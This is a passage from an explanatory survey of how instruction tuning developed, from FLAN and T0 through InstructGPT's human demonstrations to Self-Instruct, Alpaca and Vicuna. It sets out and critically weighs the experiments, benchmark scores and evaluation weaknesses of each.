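Three further experiments each varied one factor. In the first, the researchers kept three clusters for testing and trained on between one and seven of the others. Performance on the test clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, which contributed almost nothing, and had not levelled off at seven. Because the researchers always added the largest clusters first, the experiment cannot show which clusters were most valuable. In a related test, using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved results by almost 10%, but using ten templates per dataset instead of one made hardly any difference.

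The second experiment varied the size of the model. Instruction tuning clearly improved performance on unseen tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may use up a small model's capacity, whereas a large model has enough left to learn the general skill of following instructions.

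The third experiment removed the instructions to test whether training on many tasks was enough by itself. One model trained on bare inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." Another trained on inputs preceded only by the name of the task and dataset. The table gives zero-shot scores on four unseen clusters. The first row averages the scores that the paper reports for LaMDA-PT on the same datasets.

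| Prompt in finetuning | Prompt in testing | Inference | Reading | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | GPT-3-style | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |
| Input only | Instruction | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset name | Instruction | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
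| Instruction | Instruction | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |

Training with instructions gave the best average results, and Wei and colleagues conclude that it is crucial. But a model trained with dataset names instead of instructions achieved about half of the gain over the base model. A name such as "Translation: WMT'14 to French" is itself a terse instruction, so this variant does not remove instructions completely.

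The inference results fit the conclusion less well, because there the dataset names did better than instructions. The researchers attributed this to one dataset, CB, which has only 56 test examples and on which the model with names scored 83.9% to FLAN's 64.1%. Without CB, the two averages are almost identical, at about 54%. Instructions therefore made no measurable difference on inference, though they made a large one on the other three clusters.

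### T0 and the question of size

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) suspect that base models can do some tasks on request because their pretraining text happens to contain examples of those tasks. A web page that lists trivia questions with their answers, for instance, is in effect training data for answering questions. If they are right, training on tasks deliberately should produce the same ability in a smaller model.

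Their model, T0, has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth of GPT-3's. They put out an open call for prompts, and 36 people from 24 institutions contributed. The collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, and the guidelines encouraged variety. In one prompt for spotting duplicate questions, the user explains that they run Quora and asks whether they can merge two posts. The researchers kept four kinds of task out of training: inference, pronoun reference, sentence completion and choosing between senses of a word.

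T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from those four kinds of task. T0 was scored more strictly than FLAN had been. The researchers compared T0's median score across all of a dataset's prompts with GPT-3's single published score, which they suspected came from the best of several prompts. When they tested GPT-3 with ten prompts on RTE, an inference dataset, the published prompt scored 58.8% rather than the reported 63.5%. The other nine had a median of 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

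T0 lost on two datasets, HellaSwag and Winogrande. Both involve completing text, as did the tasks on which FLAN's results were weak. Removing the instruction from the HellaSwag prompt raised T0's median from 33.7% to 57.9%. Doing the same on Winogrande made no real difference, so redundant instructions can explain only the loss on HellaSwag.

Sanh and colleagues found that training on more prompts per dataset usually helped. A single prompt already brought a large improvement over the base model. Going from one to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 unseen datasets and narrowed the spread between prompts on 7. Adding prompts that reversed the task, for an average of 8, raised the median on 9 and narrowed the spread on 8. A narrow spread is not always good. GPT-3's scores on RTE hardly varied across the nine prompts because nearly all were close to chance. Increasing the number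 of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then 55 raised the median each time on all five datasets tested, but usually did not narrow the spread.

These results conflict with FLAN's in two ways. FLAN gained almost nothing from extra templates, and instruction tuning harmed its 8-billion-parameter version but helped a 3-billion-parameter version of T0. Sanh and colleagues propose that their prompts might account for both differences because they vary more in length and style than FLAN's. They also point to their base model, T5, which has an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that then writes the output. T5 was first pretrained to fill in gaps in text, which often gives better results after finetuning, and only then to continue text. FLAN has only a decoder and was pretrained only to continue text. The researchers did not test either explanation separately.

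Later evidence makes it less likely that FLAN's decoder-only design or its size alone caused the harm. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) finetuned the PaLM models, which are also decoder-only, on 1,836 tasks. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM rose from about 24% to about 49% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%. If learning 40 tasks had filled the capacity of FLAN's 8-billion-parameter version, 1,836 tasks should have been worse for a PaLM of the same size. This is not a clean comparison, because PaLM and LaMDA-PT had different pretraining, but FLAN's narrower mixture of tasks now seems a more probable cause of the harm than limited capacity.

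### From sixty tasks to two thousand

FLAN's performance was still improving as training tasks were added, so the obvious next step was to add more. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded Natural Instructions to 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Eighty-eight people contributed tasks, and other contributors reviewed each task over several rounds. The instructions are much more detailed than FLAN's, with definitions that average 57 words, compared with 8.

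Tk-Instruct is an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on 757 English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. Its training set excluded 12 categories of task reserved for testing, as well as any task that shared a source dataset with a test task. On 119 unseen English tasks, Tk-Instruct scored 9.9 ROUGE-L points higher than the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT.

Tk-Instruct's higher ROUGE-L score does not make it a better assistant than InstructGPT. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer matches the reference's wording, and Tk-Instruct was trained on hundreds of tasks whose references follow the same conventions. InstructGPT was trained to satisfy people, who may well prefer a fuller answer than the dataset's one-word label. By default, Tk-Instruct was also given two worked examples with each definition, so although the tasks were new to it, it did not have to rely on the instruction alone. Human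 judges rated its outputs at least as good as the reference in 77% of cases, which is more persuasive evidence that it could do the tasks.

Two larger collections followed in late 2022. Chung and colleagues used Flan 2022, which has 1,836 tasks. Finetuning on it raised the average score of the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, by 9.4 percentage points across their benchmarks. Meta researchers finetuned their OPT models of 30 and 175 billion parameters on OPT-IML, which has roughly 2,000 tasks.

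Results like these are hard to compare because each project used its own base model. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) removed this difference by finetuning the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on several collections. The table shows the model's MMLU scores after finetuning on each one.

| Collection | Tasks | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN (2021) | 62 | 41.4 | 34.8 |
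| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,616 | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| Flan 2022 | 1,836 | 50.3 | 52.4 |

Super-NaturalInstructions has 26 times as many tasks as the original FLAN, but the model trained on it did worse on this test. The number of tasks is therefore a poor guide to a collection's value, especially since each project defines a task differently. Natural Instructions, for example, counts the steps of a single crowdworking job as separate tasks. The 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on Flan 2022 also beat the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML model, which scored 49.1 and 47.1, although the base models again differed.

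Within one collection, more tasks did help. Longpre and colleagues finetuned five sizes of T5 on random subsets of Flan 2022, from 8 tasks up to all of them. MMLU scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks, and only the smallest model's score peaked before all the tasks were included. On this trend, each added task helps less, so going from 180 tasks to 1,800 would raise scores about as much as going from 18 to 180. On tasks that were in the training data, performance peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell as the added tasks interfered with them, though the larger models peaked later and lost less.

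Chung and colleagues saw stronger signs of saturation in PaLM, where most of the improvement came from the first 282 tasks. They suggest that the later tasks may not have been very different from the earlier ones, or that finetuning may mainly teach a model to express what it already knows, for which a few hundred tasks are enough. Longpre and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They warn that tasks beyond 1,800 may bring little unless they add diversity and quality, and that too many tasks from one source can saturate a model.

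The meaning of "held out" had also loosened by this time. Wei and colleagues removed a whole type of task from the training data before testing on it. The Flan 2022 training data excluded MMLU but included many other question-answering datasets, so MMLU tests new questions in a familiar kind of task. Gains on MMLU are real, but they are weaker evidence that a model will follow instructions for unfamiliar kinds of task.

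Prompt format mattered about as much as the number of tasks. Flan 2022 mixes zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts, and chain-of-thought examples, in which the output works through the reasoning before giving the answer. Making as few as 5% of the training prompts few-shot markedly improved zero-shot performance, and including zero-shot prompts improved few-shot performance, although Longpre and colleagues had expected a small model to face a trade-off between these formats. Removing the balancing between data sources lowered the zero-shot MMLU score from 50.3 to 45.4.

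Leaving out inverted tasks, such as writing a question for a given answer, produced the largest fall on that measure, to 41.7. The paper presents inversion as a way to add variety, but it may also force a model to use the instruction. If film reviews only appear with a request to judge them, a model can recognise the task from the review and ignore the request. When the same dataset also includes requests to write a review, the presence of a review is a less reliable clue to the task. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation.

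The researchers who built the original datasets favoured tasks with short answers that a program can score, and all these collections reflect that preference. Users ask for other things. Ouyang and colleagues found that, on requests from OpenAI's customers, models finetuned on FLAN or T0 data did slightly worse than a model trained to imitate answers written by people.

### Reading the instruction or learning the answer format

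A higher score on an unseen task could come from understanding the instruction or from learning something shallower, such as that an answer should be short and one of the listed options. A base model often fails by rambling or answering in the wrong words, so a model that learned only the form of an answer would still improve a great deal.

On Natural Instructions, BART averaged 20 when it received only a one-sentence prompt for each task and 30 when it also received the task's definition. Most of this gain came from classification, where the score rose from 7 to 50. The other five categories changed by between −2 and +8 points. Mishra and colleagues observe that classes are hard to convey through examples and that a definition helps. The definition of a classification task usually lists the allowed labels, and without them even a model that understood the text perfectly would score close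 to zero. Some of the gain in classification therefore probably came from knowing the labels, though the scores do not show how much.

For *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021), Ellie Pavlick and Albert Webson, who also worked on T0, wrote more than 30 prompts for inference tasks. Some described the task well, and others were deliberately irrelevant or misleading. Models given a small number of labelled examples often learned just as fast with the bad prompts as with the good ones, including models as large as GPT-3 and T0 itself. Instruction-tuned models often predicted well with misleading prompts even without examples. In the T0 paper, Sanh and colleagues therefore claim only that prompts help a model to generalise and decline to say why.

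In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained models on altered instructions. In one test, they removed the meaning of the task from its definition and left only the possible outputs. In another, they gave models worked examples with wrong answers. Models trained on either version did about as well as models trained on the originals. When training data was scarce, instruction tuning reached 43% exact matches on unseen classification tasks, compared with 42.6% for a baseline that guessed at random among the allowed labels and 30% for T5 without instruction tuning. In that setting, the whole improvement could have come from learning which answers were allowed.

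These two papers are strong evidence that a model can score well on a benchmark without understanding its instructions, but weaker evidence that instruction-tuned models cannot use instructions. Both rely heavily on classification, where the instruction adds little information. Two sentences followed by "yes", "no" and "impossible to say" already suggest an inference task, so a model that disregards a misleading question may be making a sensible guess about what the user wants. FLAN's results without instructions fit this explanation. On inference, dataset names worked as well as instructions when CB was excluded. In translation, where a sentence such as "The dog runs" doesn't indicate that the user wants it in French, the model trained on bare inputs and outputs scored 15.0 to FLAN's 30.7.

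FLAN followed some instructions but failed at others. It reversed its verdict on a film review when the researchers reversed the question. When they asked it to change the verb in a sentence to "eat" and the subject to Noam Chomsky, it made both changes. But it could not return the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead. The mention of a language seems to have triggered translation, a familiar kind of task from its training.

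### Constraints that a program can check

A better test would use instructions that a model cannot satisfy by giving a plausible answer in the usual format. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called IFEval. It has about 500 prompts, each with one or more constraints of 25 kinds, such as writing more than 400 words, using a keyword at least three times or avoiding commas. A short program checks each constraint, so scoring needs no human or model judge, and a well-written essay still fails if it uses commas when told not to.

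Under the strictest scoring, GPT-4 satisfied every constraint in about 77% of prompts, and a smaller Google model, PaLM 2 S, did so in 43%. Both developers had done much more than clone converted datasets, so the scores reflect all of their training. They still show that by 2023 a model could follow arbitrary details of an instruction, which a model that had learned only answer formats could not do. The test is also narrow, because a program can check a story's word count but not whether the story is what the user wanted.

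Once developers knew IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint, they could train on similar ones, so a high score no longer showed that a model could generalize to new kinds, as instruction tuning was meant to make it do. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* with IFBench, a benchmark of 58 new constraints that a program can check. Most models did far worse on it than on IFEval, and several leading ones scored below 50%. The researchers conclude that models had overfitted to the small set of constraints in existing benchmarks.

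Those scores are for models from the first half of 2025, and newer models may do much better. The gap between the two benchmarks is still informative because it shows that models improve most on the kinds of instruction they were trained on, which the early experiments found with whole tasks, even when the instructions are single constraints. A test can measure how well the skill generalises only while its contents differ from the training data.

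## Learning from answers written by people, 2021 to 2022

Converted datasets gave developers millions of instruction-output pairs, but few of those pairs resembled what people ask an assistant to do. A developer can instead pay people to write good answers to realistic requests and train a model to imitate those answers. Each example costs far more, so the approach is practical only if a model can learn a lot from a few thousand answers.

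### Eighty answers on sensitive topics

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, finetuned GPT-3 on 80 question-answer pairs. They wanted to change how it answered questions on sensitive topics, so they chose eight categories and wrote a position for the model to take on each. On human characteristics, for example, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten targeted categories where GPT-3 had done badly, with questions such as "What makes a person beautiful?" A professional writer wrote the answers, which were 40 to 340 words long.

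To test the finetuned models, the researchers wrote five new questions per category and generated three answers to each from every model. Three evaluators, who did not know which model had produced each answer, scored it from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the written position. The finetuned models scored higher than the originals, and their scores rose with model size, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. An automatic classifier also rated their answers as less toxic. On most standard benchmarks, the largest model stayed within 1% of its original accuracy.

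Good prose of any kind might have had this effect, so Solaiman and Dennison also finetuned control models on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. The toxicity scores of these models fell between those of the other two groups. This control is incomplete because every test prompt was a question, but the passages were not answers to questions. Some of the advantage may have come from learning to answer questions in a measured, essay-like way, not from learning the positions. Finetuning on neutral questions and answers would have separated these two effects.

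The changes were also uneven. When models completed phrases such as "People would describe her as", the most common words for women shifted from anatomy and a slur towards personality traits, but "Tomboy" also appeared.

### Imitating good answers or learning to rank them

In PALMS, the model trained only on answers the researchers wanted. Askell and colleagues tested whether it helps to train on bad answers too. They used pairs of responses in which one was better than the other. One set of models cloned the better response and never saw the worse one. Another set, which they call preference models, trained on both. A preference model gives each response a score $r$, and its loss on a pair is

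$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

The preference models' loss on a pair of responses is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and approaches zero as the better response's score rises above the other's. The researchers tested both the preference models and the imitation models on new examples, where each model had to pick the better response. They treated the response with the higher average log probability per token as the imitation model's choice.

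Preference models did much better than behaviour cloning on tasks where quality was a matter of degree, such as choosing which of two summaries of an article people had ranked higher, and their advantage often grew with model size. The two methods did about equally well when an answer was simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. Askell and colleagues find this fairly intuitive. To use behaviour cloning on answers of varying quality, a developer has to either keep only the best, which leaves less data, or train the model to imitate mediocre ones as well.

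Most of what users want from an assistant is graded in this way, so the result is a reason to expect cloning alone to fall short. But the experiment measures how well a model recognises a good answer, and a model might write good summaries even if the probabilities it assigns to other people's summaries are a poor guide to their quality. The tie on code may also make imitation look better than it is, because the base models had already been trained on a lot of Python.

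### Thirteen thousand demonstrations

OpenAI used both methods for InstructGPT, first cloning demonstrations and then applying RLHF. For the first stage, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The team screened applicants by testing how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better, and how well they answered sensitive prompts.

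The researchers wanted realistic instructions, but customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so labellers made up the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some were based on uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's API, through which developers send requests to its models. OpenAI trained a first model on answers to these prompts and released it in beta. It then collected prompts that customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, where it notified them that it might train on their prompts. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal details, took at most 200 prompts from any one user, and used prompts from different customers for training and testing.

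The training set had 12,725 prompts, of which labellers wrote 11,295 and customers wrote 1,430. The prompts were less varied than these numbers suggest, because when a labeller had written an instruction with several worked examples, the researchers made several prompts from it by changing which examples they included. Most of the demonstrations were short. Those for labellers' prompts had a median of 18 tokens and a mean of 38, while those for customers' prompts had a mean of 88. The demonstrations total about 600,000 tokens, including those held out for validation.

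Labellers had to work out what a user wanted from the prompt, and their instructions changed during the project. Under the instructions for the final evaluation, a good output answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the user worded it wrongly, and does not assume that "football" means American football. It asks for clarification if the user's request is too confusing. A polite reply to an email should not contain an excuse that the user never mentioned, but an email to Socrates can contain invented content. Researchers settled difficult cases in a shared chat room.

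### Sixteen passes over the same answers

Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised model for 16 epochs, or passes through the training data. After the first epoch, the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise, which normally means that a model is overfitting and that training should stop. But with further epochs, people's ratings of the model's outputs and the scores from the reward model kept improving.

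Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, A and B, and a bad answer, C. Labellers write A half the time and B half the time.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average loss on labellers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Late in training | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.32 |

The loss has risen by almost half, because the model now gives B a low probability and labellers still write it often. However, a user now gets the bad answer 2% of the time instead of 20%. The held-out loss measures how well the model predicts the wording a particular labeller chose, but a user would accept many wordings.

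Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but another of their measurements fits it. They gave models pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a pronoun is "he" or "she", and calculated the entropy of the choice between them, which is 1 bit when both sentences are equally probable and 0 when one has all the probability. The largest GPT-3 averaged 0.735 bits and the supervised model 0.503, so the supervised model's probabilities were more concentrated.

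Ouyang and colleagues had criticised next-token prediction on web text as a poor proxy for what users want, and a milder version of the same problem appears here, even though the text was written specially for users. Lowering the loss on the demonstrations still improved the ratings, but the loss was no longer a reliable guide to when the model was good enough.

The researchers chose the final supervised model by its reward model scores because they found that these scores predicted human preferences better than the held-out loss did. Human comparisons therefore influenced even the "supervised" model, though only in deciding which version to keep. The RLHF models started from different models, which had trained on the demonstrations for only two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in, so comparing the supervised and RLHF models does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

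### What the demonstrations achieved on their own

On requests from customers whose prompts were not in the training data, labellers liked the RLHF model's outputs best, followed by those of the supervised model, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and GPT-3 alone. To find a good few-shot prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour searching, and the team used the prompt with the highest reward model score.

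The best-known results from this work are for the RLHF models. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest RLHF model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in 71%. They also preferred it to the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time, so training on demonstrations alone had left much room for improvement.

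OpenAI reports that, with model sizes combined, labellers judged 81.1% of GPT-3's outputs appropriate for a customer assistant, compared with 88.0% for the supervised models and 90.2% for InstructGPT. Cloning alone therefore produced about three quarters of the improvement on this measure. The supervised models also invented facts less often than GPT-3 or InstructGPT.

The appendix to the InstructGPT paper has automatic scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. The TruthfulQA prompt contained six sample questions with answers, and the other tests used no worked examples unless marked otherwise. Higher scores are better except for toxicity.

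| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true (%) | 28.4 | 51.5 | 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative (%) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 68.9 |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| HellaSwag, accuracy (%) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English, BLEU | 38.9 | 36.9 | 34.3 |
| SQuADv2, reading, F1 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 59.9 |
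| DROP, reading with arithmetic, F1 | 27.5 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| DROP with worked examples, F1 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 33.3 |

Cloning nearly doubled the share of true answers on TruthfulQA but hardly changed the share that were both true and informative. Most of the added truthfulness must therefore have come from uninformative answers. When the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, 85.2% of the supervised model's answers were true, but only 20.6% were both true and informative, a smaller share than GPT-3's.

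The supervised model was the least toxic of the three when it had no instruction to be respectful, but this result is less impressive than it looks. In a separate human evaluation of toxicity, in which the models continued a sentence, labellers rated its continuations as the least natural and liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it may have been writing very short or broken text.

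"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes worse performance on standard benchmarks, which it calls an "alignment tax", as a drawback of RLHF. Its results table shows that the supervised model also did worse than GPT-3 on translation, reading and HellaSwag. The supervised model could still do DROP, at least, since it matched GPT-3 when given worked examples. Training on demonstrations of other tasks seems to have changed how it responded to DROP questions without examples. On SQuADv2, examples did not fully close the gap.

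### A million converted examples against thirteen thousand written ones

To test whether converted datasets would also work for customers, Ouyang and colleagues finetuned the largest GPT-3 separately on the FLAN and T0 collections. They took about a million examples from each and used the reward model to choose the best stopping point, 896,000 examples in both cases. That is about 70 times as many as the supervised model had, or more than four times as many if each of its 16 passes through the data is counted. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped, since the FLAN version's reward score had levelled off after 400,000 examples.

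The FLAN and T0 versions both beat plain GPT-3 and did about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt. Against the supervised model, the FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues call both versions "slightly worse" than the supervised model, which may describe the size of the difference between typical outputs, but labellers noticed that difference consistently.

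The researchers give two reasons. First, classification and question answering are common in converted datasets because a program can score them, but they made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. About 57% of requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, such as a story about a bear at the beach or five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Second, the researchers suggest that the converted datasets lack variety, at least in the kinds of inputs that users care about.

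This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed several things at once. The supervised model's training data differed in its tasks, who wrote the answers and their style. The model also had an advantage in the evaluation, because the labellers who judged the outputs came from the team that wrote its demonstrations. Tk-Instruct had the opposite advantage when it beat InstructGPT on tasks from its own collection. Longer answers may not explain much of the difference, since half of the demonstrations on labellers' prompts were 18 tokens or shorter. Ouyang and colleagues expect that the most general model would train on both converted datasets and labellers' demonstrations.

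### Code and other languages

At least 96% of the data was in English, and very little of it involved code. InstructGPT could still answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a story about a frog in ancient Greece, it wrote one in French. When they asked in Swedish, it wrote the story almost entirely in English, keeping the Swedish word for frog, "groda", as if it were a name.

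If a model can extend "do what the request asks" to kinds of request that nobody demonstrated, developers don't need to pay for demonstrations of every kind. But these examples are weak evidence that behaviour cloning produces this generalisation. They come from the 175-billion-parameter RLHF model, whose training also included more pretraining text, and the researchers did not report the same test for the supervised model. They also picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. GPT-3 could already do these tasks with careful prompting, so the tendency to do them on request is what generalised.

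InstructGPT did not generalise to every kind of question. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several possible reasons. The researchers suspect that the training set had too few questions with false premises for the model to learn to reject such premises.

### Whose intent the model learned

A model that clones demonstrations learns what their writers considered a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT is aligned to the preferences of a particular group, not to human values in general.

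Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters of them were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. Labellers saw only the prompt, not the situation it came from, and they marked the intent of 7.9% of prompts in the test set as unclear. When they compared outputs, they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two outputs would agree half the time, so a model could often satisfy one labeller and not another. The 73% figure measures agreement about which output is better, not how similar two labellers' demonstrations for the same prompt would have been.

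The researchers selected labellers who agreed with them, which may partly explain why the labellers agreed with one another. However, a second group, who were not screened and wrote no training data, agreed with one another 77% of the time and also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, so the screening does not explain the main result. These labellers came from the same two companies as the first group, so their answers cannot show how other groups of people would have judged.

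The researchers influenced the answers through the labelling instructions, and OpenAI's customers influenced them through the prompts they sent. For most of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards the employees' networks. A customer may also want something that its product's users don't. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants users to spend as much time as possible on its platform. Labellers put helpfulness first when producing training data, so the model could help a user at other people's expense. For example, InstructGPT gave tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store.

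PALMS handled the same problem by writing down the intended values. Readers can see these positions and object to them more easily than they can the combined habits of 40 contractors. Someone still has to choose the positions, and Solaiman and Dennison say that theirs reflect a US perspective and that defining positions for large groups risks marginalising minorities. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) welcomes the human involvement in PALMS but argues that the values and experiences of the engineers, writers and evaluators are critical to the result. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior* leaves open who should be consulted about such a dataset and who is accountable when an output conflicts with a user's own values.

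Ouyang and colleagues accept that no single model can suit everyone, and suggest training models that different groups could adapt to their own preferences. Cloning does not settle disagreements between labellers either, so when they would answer a sensitive question differently, a user gets one of their answers at random.

### Which models customers actually used

The first InstructGPT model, which OpenAI released in beta in January 2021, was trained only on demonstrations. A year later, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API and described RLHF as the core technique. In a footnote, OpenAI added that it had trained the deployed versions on the same human data by a "similar but slightly different" method, without saying what that method was.

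In October 2022, OpenAI published an index of its models for researchers. It said there that it had trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, the main InstructGPT models on the API, by supervised finetuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. This is behaviour cloning, but the models learned to imitate other models' outputs as well as human answers, and labellers' ratings determined which outputs were included. OpenAI did use RLHF for a later model, text-davinci-003.

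Many researchers had believed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. The online post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected this belief, which its author admitted to having shared. In a later discussion, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one side accused the company of misleading people for ten months. Another replied that the company had never explicitly made the false claim, though it had done little to clear up the confusion. The footnote gives the second view some support, but readers could not have learned from the announcement that the deployed models were trained without reinforcement learning. Research from 2022 that used text-davinci-002 to study the effects of RLHF was therefore studying a form of behaviour cloning.

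## Learning from another model's answers

Few research groups could afford to collect demonstrations like those used to train InstructGPT, which OpenAI kept private. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* that human-written pairs are very expensive, and that models now write better data than ordinary annotators in many respects, so human answers worth learning from require more skilled and expensive writers. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) observe in *Self-Instruct* that human-written instruction data also tends to lack variety, because people mostly write popular research tasks, which cover little of what users might ask. From late 2022, much open work therefore used pairs written by a model for training.

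### How GPT-3 wrote its own training data

Self-Instruct makes use of GPT-3's tendency to answer a request with more requests, which is just what someone needs who wants a long list of instructions. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one example, and put them in a pool. They then repeated four steps:

1. A program puts eight instructions from the pool into a prompt, six by people and two by GPT-3. The prompt begins "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends with "Task 9:", so GPT-3 continues the list.
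2. A few-shot prompt gets GPT-3 to label each new instruction as classification or not.
3. GPT-3 writes examples. For most tasks it writes an input, if the task needs one, and then the output. For classification it writes the possible labels first and then an input to match each. Otherwise the inputs favoured one label: for a task about detecting grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences.
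4. A program discards any instruction whose ROUGE-L similarity to one in the pool is 0.7 or higher, along with instructions about images or graphs. It also removes faulty examples, such as those that repeat the input as the output. The remaining tasks join the pool.

Self-Instruct produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples for about $600. The researchers then finetuned GPT-3 on them for $338. They masked the instructions from the training loss, and varied the layout so that the model would not depend on one format.

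The data had many errors. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. Every part was valid in 54% of the examples.

Finetuning on this data still raised GPT-3's score on 119 unseen Super-NaturalInstructions tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 ROUGE-L points. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, which had learned from human demonstrations, scored 40.8. But the 33-point gain exaggerates what GPT-3 learned. Before finetuning, it usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop, which lowers a ROUGE-L score whatever the model's ability. An 11-billion-parameter T5 with no instruction tuning scored 25.7.

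A second test used 252 new instructions about everyday uses such as email and programming. The model's share of acceptable answers was only 5 percentage points below text-davinci-001's, and far above that of GPT-3 finetuned on T0 or Super-NaturalInstructions data. The second comparison supports the argument for variety, since the models had the same base and similar amounts of finetuning data. But the judges were two of the researchers who had written the test, although they did not know which model had produced each answer.

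Wang and colleagues suggest that the faulty examples helped because most had the right format or were partly correct. GPT-3 is unlikely to have gained many facts from its own outputs. More likely, answering became its usual way of continuing an instruction. That may also be why the improvement almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions. Better outputs still brought a further gain. After text-davinci-003 rewrote every output, GPT-3 finetuned on the new version did 10% better. This is distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher.

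Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, kept human text as the output and generated only the instruction. Their model generated an instruction that each web passage could answer, then selected the best pairs for training. The resulting model beat every other model based on Meta's LLaMA on the Alpaca leaderboard, except those that used distilled data.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

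Meta released the LLaMA base models in early 2023, and researchers soon finetuned them on outputs from OpenAI's models. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani et al., 2023) simplified the Self-Instruct procedure and used text-davinci-003 to write 52,000 instruction-output pairs for less than $500. Finetuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these pairs took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation was limited and that Alpaca often stated falsehoods, such as that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam. They restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

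LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) finetuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. GPT-4 gave marks out of ten to answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, which led to the claim that it had over 90% of ChatGPT's quality. But LLaMA with no finetuning got 74% of Vicuna's total when GPT-4 compared those two, so even a poor assistant scored well on this scale. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers about code and mathematics.

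### Testing the imitators on facts and code

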